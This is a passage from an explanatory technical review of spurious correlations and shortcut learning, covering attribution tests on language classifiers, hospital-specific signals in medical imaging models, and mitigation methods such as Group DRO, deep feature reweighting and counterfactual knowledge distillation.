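| WinoGrande | 79% | 90% |

They take this to mean that larger models find subtler associations. The scores alone do not establish that, because a model that had improved at the intended task would also score higher.

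### What counts as spurious

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. It arises by chance, or because a third variable affects both of the others. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 machine learning papers and found that very few used this definition. Most judged a correlation by its practical effects, and some gave more than one reason for objecting to it:

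| Reason for calling a correlation spurious | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It does not hold on new data | 126 | 44% |
| It is not relevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| It causes harm | 80 | 28% |
| A person would not use it | 53 | 18% |
| It is not causal | 12 | 4% |

These reasons can conflict. Minority groups receive a great deal of online abuse, so mentions of them are associated with abusive comments. Bell and Wang describe this association as true and stable, but using it in a moderation system does harm because the system will also penalise harmless mentions. In CelebA, gender is irrelevant to recognising hair colour and is also a protected attribute, but Bell and Wang think the correlation between gender and hair colour is unlikely to do much harm by reinforcing stereotypes.

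Each reason also depends on a judgment that doesn't come from the data. Judging stability requires choosing the settings in which a correlation should hold, because no correlation holds under every possible distribution. For example, a classifier that works in another city may fail on another continent. Judging human-likeness requires an account of how people do the task, and Bell and Wang note that visual perception differs between societies. Requiring human-likeness also conflicts with the aim of building systems that outperform people.

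Whether a feature is relevant depends on the target. Bell and Wang describe a photograph from ImageNet, a large image dataset, of a man posing with a fish he has caught. Its only label is "tench", so the man counts as irrelevant, though he would matter to someone sorting pictures by activity. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* adds that the strength of a correlation doesn't determine whether it is spurious. Even a perfect correlation can be spurious, like that of x3 in the four-row table.

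A non-causal predictor can still be worth keeping if it is stable. In an example from Bell and Wang, the phase of the moon affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. Brightening the night would not change the tides, but a model without a lunar calendar could still predict them fairly well from the light. Its predictions would fail near new street lamps but keep working wherever the moon remained the main source of light. The tabular comparison in the section on environments also supports keeping such predictors, because using every feature beat using only the presumed causes.

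Schwartz and Stanovsky make a similar case for language. When people ask who the president of the United States is, they usually mean the current one, but the right answer changes if they are discussing 2019 or a television drama. A model trained on data that balanced out this default would have no default answer when the context is missing. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social biases, where they want models to have no default. They also think a model should sometimes decline to answer. One sentiment classifier was 99.99% confident that a review was positive, although the reviewer had written only that, to their great surprise, the film was different from what they had expected. The words "great" and "surprise" were among the most influential in the classifier's decision.

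### Testing whether a model uses an association

An audit of the data cannot show which spurious associations a model uses, even if everyone agrees on which associations are spurious. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) tested whether a model used one such association. Some IMDB reviews contain the reviewer's score out of ten, although the task is to infer the sentiment from the rest of the text. They trained the language model BERT on 5,000 reviews and then changed the scores in 100 test reviews. Deleting the score reversed 9% of the predictions. Replacing it with ten minus the score reversed 34%, and giving positive reviews a 1 and negative reviews a 10 reversed 38%. The last two changes show that the model uses the score, but they overstate how often a normal prediction depends on it, because they add evidence that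 contradicts the rest of the review.

Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK automates the search for candidate features and the test of the model. For MNLI, it starts with 5,000 examples. The large language model GPT-4o reads them in batches without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that each pattern's code matches its description. After removing faulty and duplicate patterns, UNMASK tests whether each remaining one is associated with a label, then repeats the test on examples set aside for this purpose. For MNLI, this reduced 625 candidates to 172 distinct patterns, from which UNMASK selected ten.

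It then tests the trained classifier on examples where the pattern is present but the correct label differs from the one associated with it. If the classifier relies on the pattern, it should wrongly predict the associated label more often on these examples than on examples without the pattern. All ten passed this test for both BERT and RoBERTa, two language models from 2018 and 2019. Passing doesn't prove that the classifier uses the pattern, because examples with the pattern may have something else in common.

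The final step resembles the flip test. GPT-4o rewrites an example to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new version without being told the intended answer. UNMASK counts a pattern as used if removing it lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than three percentage points on average, and the fall is statistically significant. By this standard, BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six, with the same result in three training runs of each. Five of the ten were:

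| Pattern in MNLI | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average change for BERT, in points | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | used | used |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | used | used |
| Negation word in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | used | used |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | used | not shown |
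| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise; "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | not shown | not shown |

The last pattern is weak evidence that a model may not use a strong association in the data, although Ravuru and Srivastava cite it as proof. Only 27 distinct edited examples were available, and BERT's average fall of 7.4 points was close to the 7.9 points for negation, which had 421 examples. They calculate that the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the observed size.

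The three patterns that BERT used and RoBERTa did not are better evidence. Both models were trained on the same dataset and tested on the same edited examples, so neither the associations nor the edits can explain the difference. These tests also had only 47 to 78 examples each, so RoBERTa may still use the patterns slightly.

A human reviewer checked 50 of the edited MNLI pairs and found that five had arguably changed label, usually to neutral. If a tenth of all the labels changed, a classifier that used no shortcut could show a fall of up to ten points, as large as several of the measured effects. For the three patterns that only BERT used, RoBERTa's small response suggests that label changes were not the main cause of the fall. GPT-4o also often removed several patterns at once, so the fall for one pattern may include the effects of others.

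UNMASK selected ten patterns strongly associated with the label from each of two film-review datasets, IMDB and SST-2. All were based on evaluative words and phrases. Thirteen of the twenty had enough examples to test, and BERT used none of those by UNMASK's standard, though this came from a single training run. The edits used in the test had to preserve the sentiment, so the rest of the review still expressed it. The result therefore suggests that BERT did not depend on those particular words, but leaves open how much it relied on evaluative words in general. It also doesn't cover the numerical score, which Pezeshkpour and colleagues had shown that BERT could use, because that was not among the ten IMDB patterns.

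A positive result does not settle whether a feature is spurious either. In CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, both models used all ten selected patterns. Six contained words for religious, racial or sexual identities, and removing those patterns lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 43 to 52 points. Removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" lowered it the most, by 67 points. Many people would consider insults part of what makes a comment toxic, in which case the classifier is right to use them.

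### Associations in preference data

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search on RewardBench 2, a collection of prompts with preferred and rejected responses. Developers use it to evaluate reward models, which score a chatbot's answers and can supply the feedback for training it. The associations varied between the subsets of the collection:

| Subset | Pattern in the response | Associated with | Odds ratio |
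|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Refusal of a prompt about personal information | preferred | 161 |
| Safety | Apologetic words | preferred | 25.5 |
| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | preferred | 22.7 |
| Focus | More than 300 words | rejected | 6.39 |
| Factuality | Section headings | preferred | 2.83 |

In the subset on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns had a significant association. Ravuru and Srivastava note that the subset may contain no surface clues, or their patterns may have been unable to express them.

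The paper describes its findings as recovering known biases of reward models, but it does not test a reward model on these data. The strongest association in the table is with refusing to disclose someone's personal information, which may be what the people who built the Safety subset wanted rather than a shortcut. The opening phrase in the Math subset is a more plausible shortcut, because it can precede a wrong answer as easily as a right one. Testing whether a reward model uses the phrase would require adding or removing it while leaving the mathematics unchanged, then comparing the scores.

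## Observation of classifiers in use

The best-documented cases of classifiers using shortcuts come from medicine. Testing a classifier on images from the hospital that supplied its training images rarely reveals a shortcut, because the spurious association still holds there. Researchers therefore test it on images from elsewhere. No one specified the target function in these studies, so when accuracy falls, researchers still have to work out why.

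### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. In a table that pools Mount Sinai and the NIH, any feature that reveals the hospital is therefore strongly associated with the label.

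They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random image with pneumonia a higher score than a random image without it. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
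| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The classifier trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The other columns suggest that this gap arose because the first score was inflated, rather than because the classifier got worse in Indiana. On each hospital's images separately, it did about as well as the classifier trained at that hospital alone. It did better only on the pooled images, where in nearly three-quarters of the pairs used to compute the AUC, the pneumonia image comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the images, would give an AUC of 0.861. The score of 0.815 is the highest in the Indiana column, but only 39 Indiana images had the pneumonia label, so the differences within that column could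 easily be due to chance.

The Mount Sinai classifier also scored higher on the pooled images than on images from either hospital alone, although it was not trained on any NIH images. Some difference between the two hospitals' patients or images must therefore raise the pooled score even when a classifier has not been trained on both. To isolate the effect of prevalence, Zech and colleagues built five training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

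| Pneumonia rate, NIH / Mount Sinai | AUC on the two hospitals, pooled | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The pooled score rose whichever hospital had more of the cases, which is good evidence that the classifiers used features that reveal the hospital. If Mount Sinai's patients had just looked sicker, the score would have risen only when Mount Sinai had more of the cases. The evidence that using these features made the classifiers worse in Indiana is weaker, because the 95% confidence intervals for the lowest Indiana figure (0.552 to 0.730) and the balanced one (0.645 to 0.819) overlap.

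### The metal marker

Zech and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise which hospital an image came from. It was right on 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Heatmaps of the regions that influenced its output highlighted a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right.

This marker has become the standard explanation of the study. In their survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write that pneumonia classifiers rely on the metal markers instead of learning the signs of the disease. The original evidence doesn't show this, because the heatmaps came from the classifier that recognised hospitals, not from one that detected pneumonia. Even that classifier did not need the marker, so covering every marker would leave the hospital easy to recognise. When Zech and colleagues divided 100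 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of 35.7 regions per image were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suggest that scanner settings, image processing or file compression leave traces across the whole picture.

The same problem can arise within one hospital. Another classifier separated portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error on 6,254 test images. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. Zech and colleagues later found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's images were stored with light and dark reversed. They noticed this only when they looked at the images by hand. A classifier that used the difference between the departments' images to predict pneumonia would score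 higher in a test on new Mount Sinai patients.

### Other reasons for a fall in accuracy

Accuracy can fall at a new hospital even if the classifier uses no shortcut, because the patients differ. Suppose a classifier detects 95% of extensive pneumonias and 60% of faint ones. It will detect 88% of all cases at a hospital where 80% are extensive, but 67% at one where 20% are. Most of Mount Sinai's images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's were of outpatients, so the proportion of extensive cases probably differed between them.

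Labels can also differ between hospitals. Mount Sinai's labelling program marked an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two hospitals used, so the target function was not quite the same at all three. Even if the hospitals agree on the target, a classifier that is always right about the disease will appear to be 95% accurate where 5% of the recorded labels are wrong and 80% accurate where 20% are.

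When the equipment changes, it is harder to tell whether a shortcut caused a network's errors, because the same feature can be involved either way. A network may do badly on images from an unfamiliar scanner because it learned to associate the old scanner with the disease, or because the new images are unlike anything in its training data, as in the brightness example of feature contamination.

A classifier's performance can fall even when the hospital stays the same. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of chest X-rays from the same institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first set, which covered 9,860 patients up to February 2021, and 0.67 on the second, which covered 5,893 patients up to January 2022. Image features that identify the institution cannot by themselves explain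 this gap. The later set includes patients from a stage of the pandemic when vaccines and new variants had changed who fell ill and how badly. Shenouda and colleagues also redivided the first set 200 times, because the score depends partly on which patients are used for training.

Shortcuts were nevertheless a concern with COVID-19. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* notes that researchers built many classifiers for it during the pandemic and that very few did well in clinical tests. According to *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, DeGrave and colleagues showed in 2021 that such classifiers could exploit confounding factors instead of signs of disease. This could happen if a developer took all the COVID-19 images from one source and all the others from a second. The source would then determine the label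 in every row, as x3 does in the four-row table.

A classifier can have steady accuracy and still rely on a shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which is easy to see on an X-ray. A classifier that detects tubes could score well at every hospital that treats its patients this way, but Zech and colleagues point out that it might miss collapsed lungs in an emergency department, where patients arrive without tubes. Surgical markings in skin photographs raise the same concern. If doctors everywhere draw on the skin around moles that worry them, the ink will predict melanoma everywhere, and testing at a second clinic will not expose a classifier that relies on it.

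### Drinking habits in knee X-rays

In a 2024 study, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained neural networks on knee X-rays from the NIH-funded Osteoarthritis Initiative to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Knee X-rays are unlikely to show either, so the networks' accuracy was evidence that they relied on irrelevant features. *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don’t*, from Dartmouth Health, which led the study, describes the accuracy as surprising. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, an independent commentary, calls the accuracy for beans moderate.

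Nobody thinks that eating beans leaves a mark on the knee, so if a classifier can predict it from a knee X-ray, it must be using something else that the image reveals about the patient or the clinic. This is clear without waiting for accuracy to fall at a new site. Ocean State Media's *Dartmouth study shows AI could be double edged sword in medical research* lists race, gender, the city where the X-ray was taken and the model of the machine as candidates. Race is more plausible than it may seem, since *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* describes work by Gichoya and colleagues in which neural networks recognised patients' racial identity from chest X-rays, which nobody had known was possible.

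According to Ocean State Media, the networks used these variables to identify beer drinkers. That is probably broadly right, but the fact that a network can predict the city from an X-ray does not show how much the beer prediction depends on the city. Dartmouth Health reports that the researchers' attempts to remove the suspected features were only marginally successful, because the networks learned other patterns instead. In the terms of John and colleagues, the features were weakly relevant, like X2 and X4 in Correlated XOR. If removing one such feature doesn't change accuracy, the network may still have been using it.

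Similar results have been better received when the target seemed more reasonable. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics* also describes networks that predicted smoking status and blood pressure from photographs of the retina, and patients' pain from knee X-rays, and presents these as discoveries. Doctors can see blood vessels in the retina, so a link with blood pressure makes sense to them. That judgment rests on medical knowledge, since accuracy alone would equally support the claim about beans. Heatmaps are not enough either, because the bean classifier also produced heatmaps, which *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* calls spurious.

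### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Pathologists diagnose cancer by looking at thin slices of stained tissue under a microscope. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently, so their images look slightly different. Many developers now start from a pathology foundation model, a network trained on very large numbers of these images. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the developer trains a small classifier on the embeddings for a particular diagnosis. If the embeddings show which hospital an image came from, any classifier trained on them could use that information.

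de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models on 2,000 small image patches covering five cancer types and five sources. The data contained 20 of the 25 possible combinations, with 100 patches for each. Logistic regression on the embeddings from one model, Phikon-v2, identified the cancer type of 83% of patches and the source of 99%. For Virchow2 the figures were 79% and 96%. The lower figures for cancer partly reflect the task, because some patches contain too little tissue detail to identify the cancer, whereas every patch has been stained and scanned.

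To compare the two kinds of information more directly, de Jong and colleagues looked at the 50 patches whose embeddings were closest to each patch. Their robustness index is

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same source),

with both counts added up over all patches. If 30 of the 50 neighbours share the cancer type and 40 share the source, the index is 0.75. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, and only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. In this dataset a random pair of patches has the same 21% chance of sharing a cancer type as of sharing a source, so embeddings that contained neither kind of information would score about 1. A score near 1 therefore does not mean that a model has left the hospital out, and Virchow2's embeddings still reveal it 96% of the time.

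The index measures what the embeddings contain. To see whether this caused errors, de Jong and colleagues used a classifier that gives each patch the most common label among its nearest neighbours. For breast and colon patches that it labelled wrongly, they examined the neighbours responsible. Both cancers came from all five sources, so if the source made no difference, about a fifth of those neighbours would share the patch's source. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. This is stronger evidence than a fall in accuracy because it connects particular errors to the suspected feature. But it applies directly only to classifiers that copy their neighbours' labels. Logistic regression could learn to ignore the numbers that record the source. It was also wrong more often on patches that the first classifier got wrong because of the source, which fits the same explanation, but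 those patches might be hard for both methods for other reasons.

De Jong and colleagues doubted that anyone could remove the hospital information afterwards without losing some of the biology. *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (2025) later found little loss in one test, after training an additional component to hide which hospital each breast cancer image came from. The hospital clusters in one model's embeddings largely disappeared, while the best model's accuracy in classifying the disease fell from 94% to 93%. On that dataset, at least, the disease classifier hardly needed the hospital signal, although it was available.

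*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 20 models and found deficits in all of them. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, the data included about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres, and the hospital could be identified from the embeddings with 88–98% accuracy. BIFOLD also describes a case in which a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital associated with healthy tissue in training.

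Models with a lower robustness index also did worse on new data, but this correlation alone does not show that the hospital information caused the worse performance. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that robustness in the same comparison was correlated with the amount of training data (ρ = 0.692), and more training data could improve performance at new hospitals for other reasons.

*Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) deals with this by keeping the model the same and raising the correlation between hospital and diagnosis step by step, much as Zech and colleagues changed the pneumonia rates. In its experiments on classifying whole slides, accuracy fell consistently as the correlation rose, across models and datasets. The drop was smaller with a method that learns how much weight to give each patch before combining them, so the damage depends on the classifier as well as the embeddings. CONCH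 and KEEP, two models trained on images together with text, had the weakest hospital signatures. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) also found that KEEP's embeddings were only loosely grouped by hospital, but that those of another model, PLIP, were strongly grouped.

*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance* tested seven models on 14 kinds of soft-tissue tumour. Unlike de Jong and colleagues, it concluded that two of the models, UNI-v2 and TITAN, give priority to biology over staining and scanning. Even the best models lost 6–10% of their accuracy on slides stained at other institutions, and differences between scanners were a major cause. Adding a few of those slides to the training data removed much of the loss. We would expect this if the slides were merely unfamiliar, but the new slides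 could also have weakened a shortcut by breaking the association between stain and tumour, so the recovery does not show which explanation is right.

Some of the disagreement comes from what each group measured. De Jong and colleagues studied small patches, whereas TITAN produces one embedding for a whole slide. The tumour study itself found more scanner-related structure in the patch-level models. The two conclusions are also compatible, because an embedding can be organised mainly by biology and still contain enough information about the hospital for a classifier to use when that information helps predict the training labels.

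*Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features* (Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues, 2026) reports that performance falls on external data and that the embeddings contain information identifying the dataset. Together, these findings make a shortcut more plausible, but the embeddings would probably contain this information even if performance fell because the patients were different.

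### Separating the explanations

Researchers can test the possible causes of a fall in accuracy in different ways:

| Possible cause | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Shortcut | Changing only the suspected feature moves predictions towards the label associated with it in training |
| Different patients | The gap closes when the comparison uses patients of similar age and severity |
| Different labels | The gap closes when the same experts relabel images from both hospitals |
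| Unfamiliar equipment | Accuracy falls on images of the same tissue from a new scanner, even if scanner and label were unrelated in training |

A researcher can test a suspected feature by predicting the label from it alone. The rule that ranked patients only by hospital did this, and its AUC of 0.861 showed how much a classifier could gain from the hospital in the pooled data. When the feature is spread through an image, the researcher can instead cover the part that shows the disease. *Mask of Truth* covers different parts of medical images and measures how well classifiers still perform. Its chest X-ray results are strong evidence that classifiers could use parts of the image that are irrelevant to the diagnosis.

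For glaucoma, an eye disease, the performance figures from the same test showed no sign of a shortcut. *Mask of Truth* cautions that one may still exist, because a classifier can use the wrong feature within the correct region. The test can also suggest a shortcut that the classifier relies on little in normal use. For example, a classifier may predict well from the edge of an X-ray when the lungs are hidden but make little use of the edge when the lungs are visible.

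Editing only the feature in an image comes closest to the flip test. With tissue, this can be done physically. Kömen and colleagues describe work by Filiot and colleagues, who applied different stains and scanners to the same slides and found substantial changes in the embeddings. Differences in patient or disease can't explain these changes, because the slides were the same. Whether the changes would alter a diagnosis depends on the classifier that uses the embeddings.

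For X-rays, researchers have to edit the image. *RoentMod* uses an image generator to add one abnormality to a normal chest X-ray, then checks what existing classifiers predict for other abnormalities. The edit often raised their predicted probabilities too. This would happen if the classifiers had learned which diseases tend to occur together and used one as a sign of another. But it could also happen because fluid in the lungs and pneumonia can look alike on an X-ray, or because a generator trained on real patients may add traces of a second disease. A radiologist would need to check that each edit changed only what was intended.

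Matched subgroups require no editing. A researcher compares patients who are alike in diagnosis, severity and age but differ in the suspected feature, and checks whether the classifier treats them differently. Matching uses up data quickly. If Indiana's 39 pneumonia cases were divided by severity and then by scanner, few groups would have more than a handful of patients. Researchers can match patients only on information that was recorded. Zech and colleagues gave men and women the same pneumonia rate in their five training sets, but they lacked detailed information about the patients, which they name as the main limitation on explaining why the classifiers behaved differently at each hospital.

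## Trials of methods that reduce shortcuts

To stop a classifier from using a suspected shortcut, some methods add information that the training table lacks, such as a missing row with its correct label. Others add no information but change which function the learner selects from those that fit the table. Only new information can rule out any of these functions, but changing the selection can still help if the table already contains rows that contradict the shortcut and ordinary training makes poor use of them, as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR model.

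### Counterfactual edits

To make a counterfactual edit, someone changes only one feature of an existing example and labels the result according to the target. The original and the edited example form a pair for the pair test. In the four-row table, flipping x3 in each row gives the four missing rows, 001, 010, 100 and 111, so four labelled edits complete the table.

Contrast sets use such edits for testing. Experts make small changes to test examples, usually ones that reverse the correct label, and check whether the classifier's answer changes too. Flipping x2 in 011 gives 001 and changes the label from 1 to 0, but model B still outputs 1 because x3 has not changed.

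Nobody can edit every feature of every example, so editors have to guess which edits will be informative. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses the classifier itself to choose them. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe the procedure for images:

1. Train a classifier in the ordinary way.
2. For each image, use an image generator to make a small, realistic change that reverses the classifier's answer.
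3. Ask a teacher, such as a doctor, whether the correct label has changed too.
4. If it has not, add the new image to the training data with the original label. If it has, discard the image.
5. Retrain the classifier on the enlarged data.

The smallest change to row 000 that reverses model B's answer is to flip x3. The teacher labels the resulting row, 001, as 0, so CFKD adds it to the table. Repeating this for the other three rows completes the table. The generator only proposes rows, and the information about the target comes from the teacher. CFKD can therefore work even when the training data contain no counterexamples to the shortcut, as long as the generator can produce the missing combinations and the teacher labels them correctly.

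### Training for the worst group

A group label records an example's class together with the value of a suspected spurious feature, as in "waterbird on land". Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues developed for neural networks, uses these labels to minimise the error on the worst group instead of the average error:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of L_g(θ).

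Here θ is the network's weights, and L_g is the average loss on group g. In practice the algorithm trains on all groups at once and raises a group's weight when that group's loss is high. It can also add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of examples in the group and C is a setting. With groups of 8 and 392 images, this adds 0.35C to the small group's loss and 0.05C to the large group's, so the small group gets more weight.

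A large network can memorise the few examples in a small group. Its loss is then close to zero in every group, even though it still follows the shortcut on new images. Delzer and Bender explain that Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined the objective with strong weight decay, which keeps the weights small, and stopped training early.

In the four-row table, the groups are combinations of y and x3. Two of the four groups are empty, and models A and B both have zero error on the other two, so the Group DRO objective does not favour either model. If all eight rows are present but four are rare, model B is always wrong in two of the groups, and the objective favours model A. The rare rows already rule out y = x3, so Group DRO only gives them more weight in training.

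When labels are noisy, the choice of groups can determine which feature the classifier uses. In the pooled data from hospitals A and B, the features c and s each match the label in 80% of rows, and nothing else distinguishes them. If an analyst groups the rows by label and s, a classifier that follows c is right 80% of the time whether or not s matches the label, while one that follows s is always wrong when s does not match. Group DRO therefore selects c. If the analyst groups by label and c instead, it selects s for the same reason. The result depends on the analyst's judgment about which feature is spurious, and group DRO cannot test that judgment.

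### Retraining the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) also uses group labels, but only to retrain the network's last layer, which turns the features the network has extracted into an answer. The developer trains the whole network in the ordinary way, freezes the earlier layers, and then retrains the last layer on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. DFR assumes that the earlier layers have already extracted the core features and that the last layer merely gives too much weight to the spurious ones.

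Kirichenko and colleagues, who developed DFR, recommend retraining on examples that were not used to train the network. In their experiment, a balanced set a quarter the size of the training data gave results similar to those of Group DRO. Like Group DRO, DFR requires examples from every group. New rows in the balanced set add information, whereas retraining only on rows from the original table just changes how much each row counts.

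### A trial with eight images per minority group

Earlier studies of Group DRO and DFR usually had hundreds of training images in each minority group. Delzer and Bender tested these methods with far fewer. They used one small medical dataset as it was. Each of the other datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images, which were held out for choosing settings. Each minority group had eight training images and two validation images.

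The comparison used five tasks, most of them in two versions. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class had one value of the spurious feature and 98% of the other class had the opposite value. In the asymmetric version, only one class had this association, and the other was split evenly between the two values. The network was ResNet-18, trained from random weights. The comparison also included RR-ClArC, which uses group labels to find the direction in the network's internal values that corresponds to the spurious feature. It then penalises the network for responding to changes in that direction.

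Worst-group accuracy on the test images, in per cent, was:

| Task and spurious feature | Version | Before | DFR | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square; background brightness | symmetric | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 53.6 | 88.3 |
| | asymmetric | 12.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 | 81.0 | 78.0 |
| Smiling; opacity of a watermark | symmetric | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 32.6 | 51.2 |
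| | asymmetric | 1.0 | 1.5 | 42.7 | 65.4 | 84.4 |
| Blond hair; gender | symmetric | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 55.8 | 52.1 |
| | asymmetric | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.0 | 66.1 | 67.9 |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital | symmetric | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 68.7 | 45.9 |
| | asymmetric | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 | 54.9 | 36.2 |
| Stage of an ovarian follicle; its size | original data | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Before correction, most of the networks labelled every training image correctly, including the eight in each minority group. But on the squares they scored only 1.8% on the worst group of new images, so they had memorised the minority images.

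This memorisation also explains much of DFR's weak performance. Delzer and Bender had no spare images, so they retrained the last layer on 32 of the original training images, eight from each group. In most cases the network already labelled all 32 correctly, which left almost no error to correct. DFR gave the best result of any method on the follicle dataset, which supplied 93 images per group, only 81.6% of which the network labelled correctly beforehand. The trial therefore tested DFR with very little data and without the fresh examples that its developers recommend. Group DRO was also at a disadvantage, because it started from the biased network instead of training a new one.

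CFKD had the highest worst-group accuracy on four of the nine datasets and the highest average across groups on six, but it lowered worst-group accuracy on the asymmetric tissue images. Its teacher was a classifier trained on a version of the data with equal-sized groups, so the teacher's labels gave CFKD information that the other methods didn't have. (Bender also helped to develop CFKD.) The trial is good evidence that labelled counterexamples help when the teacher is reliable, but it doesn't show that CFKD would beat DFR if both had the balanced data.

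### Group labels for choosing a model

Most of these methods also use group labels after training. A developer usually trains a model with many settings, or saves it at many points during training, and keeps the version that does best on validation data. If the validation data contain the same spurious association as the training data, choosing by overall accuracy will favour a version that uses the shortcut. Delzer and Bender therefore chose versions by their average accuracy across groups. For CFKD, they instead used the share of edits that the teacher agreed had changed the class.

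With two validation images in a minority group, the measured accuracy for that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Suppose one version of a classifier is right on 60% of all such images and another on 40%, and their errors are independent. On the two validation images, the better version scores higher only 48% of the time, the two tie 35% of the time, and the worse version scores higher 18% of the time. With 100 validation images in the group, the worse version would score higher less than 1% of the time.

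When Delzer and Bender repeated the trial with group labels inferred by software, Group DRO scored 40.8% on the worst group of the symmetric smiling task, up from 4.8% with the true labels. Many of the inferred labels were wrong, so they probably did not cause the improvement. On the symmetric squares, the inferred labels were almost identical to the true ones, but RR-ClArC's score rose from 53.6% to 75.2%. Differences of 20 points between methods in this trial may therefore be due to luck in choosing a version.

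Inferring the groups was difficult. The software, SpRAy, makes a heatmap for each image and groups similar heatmaps. It worked well when the spurious feature was background brightness. In the symmetric smiling task, it assigned 30 images to one of the minority groups, but only 20% of them belonged there. It produced no usable labels for gender, and often sorted those photographs by background colour instead. On some tissue images, it picked out a black bar that happened to appear in only one class.

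Even in the successful cases, Delzer and Bender often had to try many settings and inspect the clusters by eye, knowing which feature they were looking for. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could have obtained the same labels. Automated grouping therefore reduces annotation work, but a person still has to judge which grouping corresponds to a spurious feature.

### Upweighting a first model's errors

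Just Train Twice (JTT) infers the minority examples from a first model's errors. A developer trains this weaker model, then trains the final model with more weight on the training examples that the first one got wrong. The method assumes that the first model follows the shortcut and that most of its errors are on examples where the shortcut fails.

Suppose x3 matches the label in 90% of rows and the first model outputs x3, so it is wrong on the other 10%. Giving those rows nine times the weight makes the two groups' total weights equal, so x3 no longer predicts the label by itself. The final model can then learn x1 XOR x2 instead of relying on x3. But in the four-row table, the first model makes no errors, so there are no rows to upweight.

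The same procedure can remove a core feature. Suppose the correct label is x3, but annotators mislabelled 10% of the rows at random. The first model again outputs x3 and disagrees with 10% of the labels. Upweighting those rows ninefold makes x3 useless for predicting the labels and trains the final model on the annotators' mistakes. EIIL has the same weakness.

### ShortcutProbe

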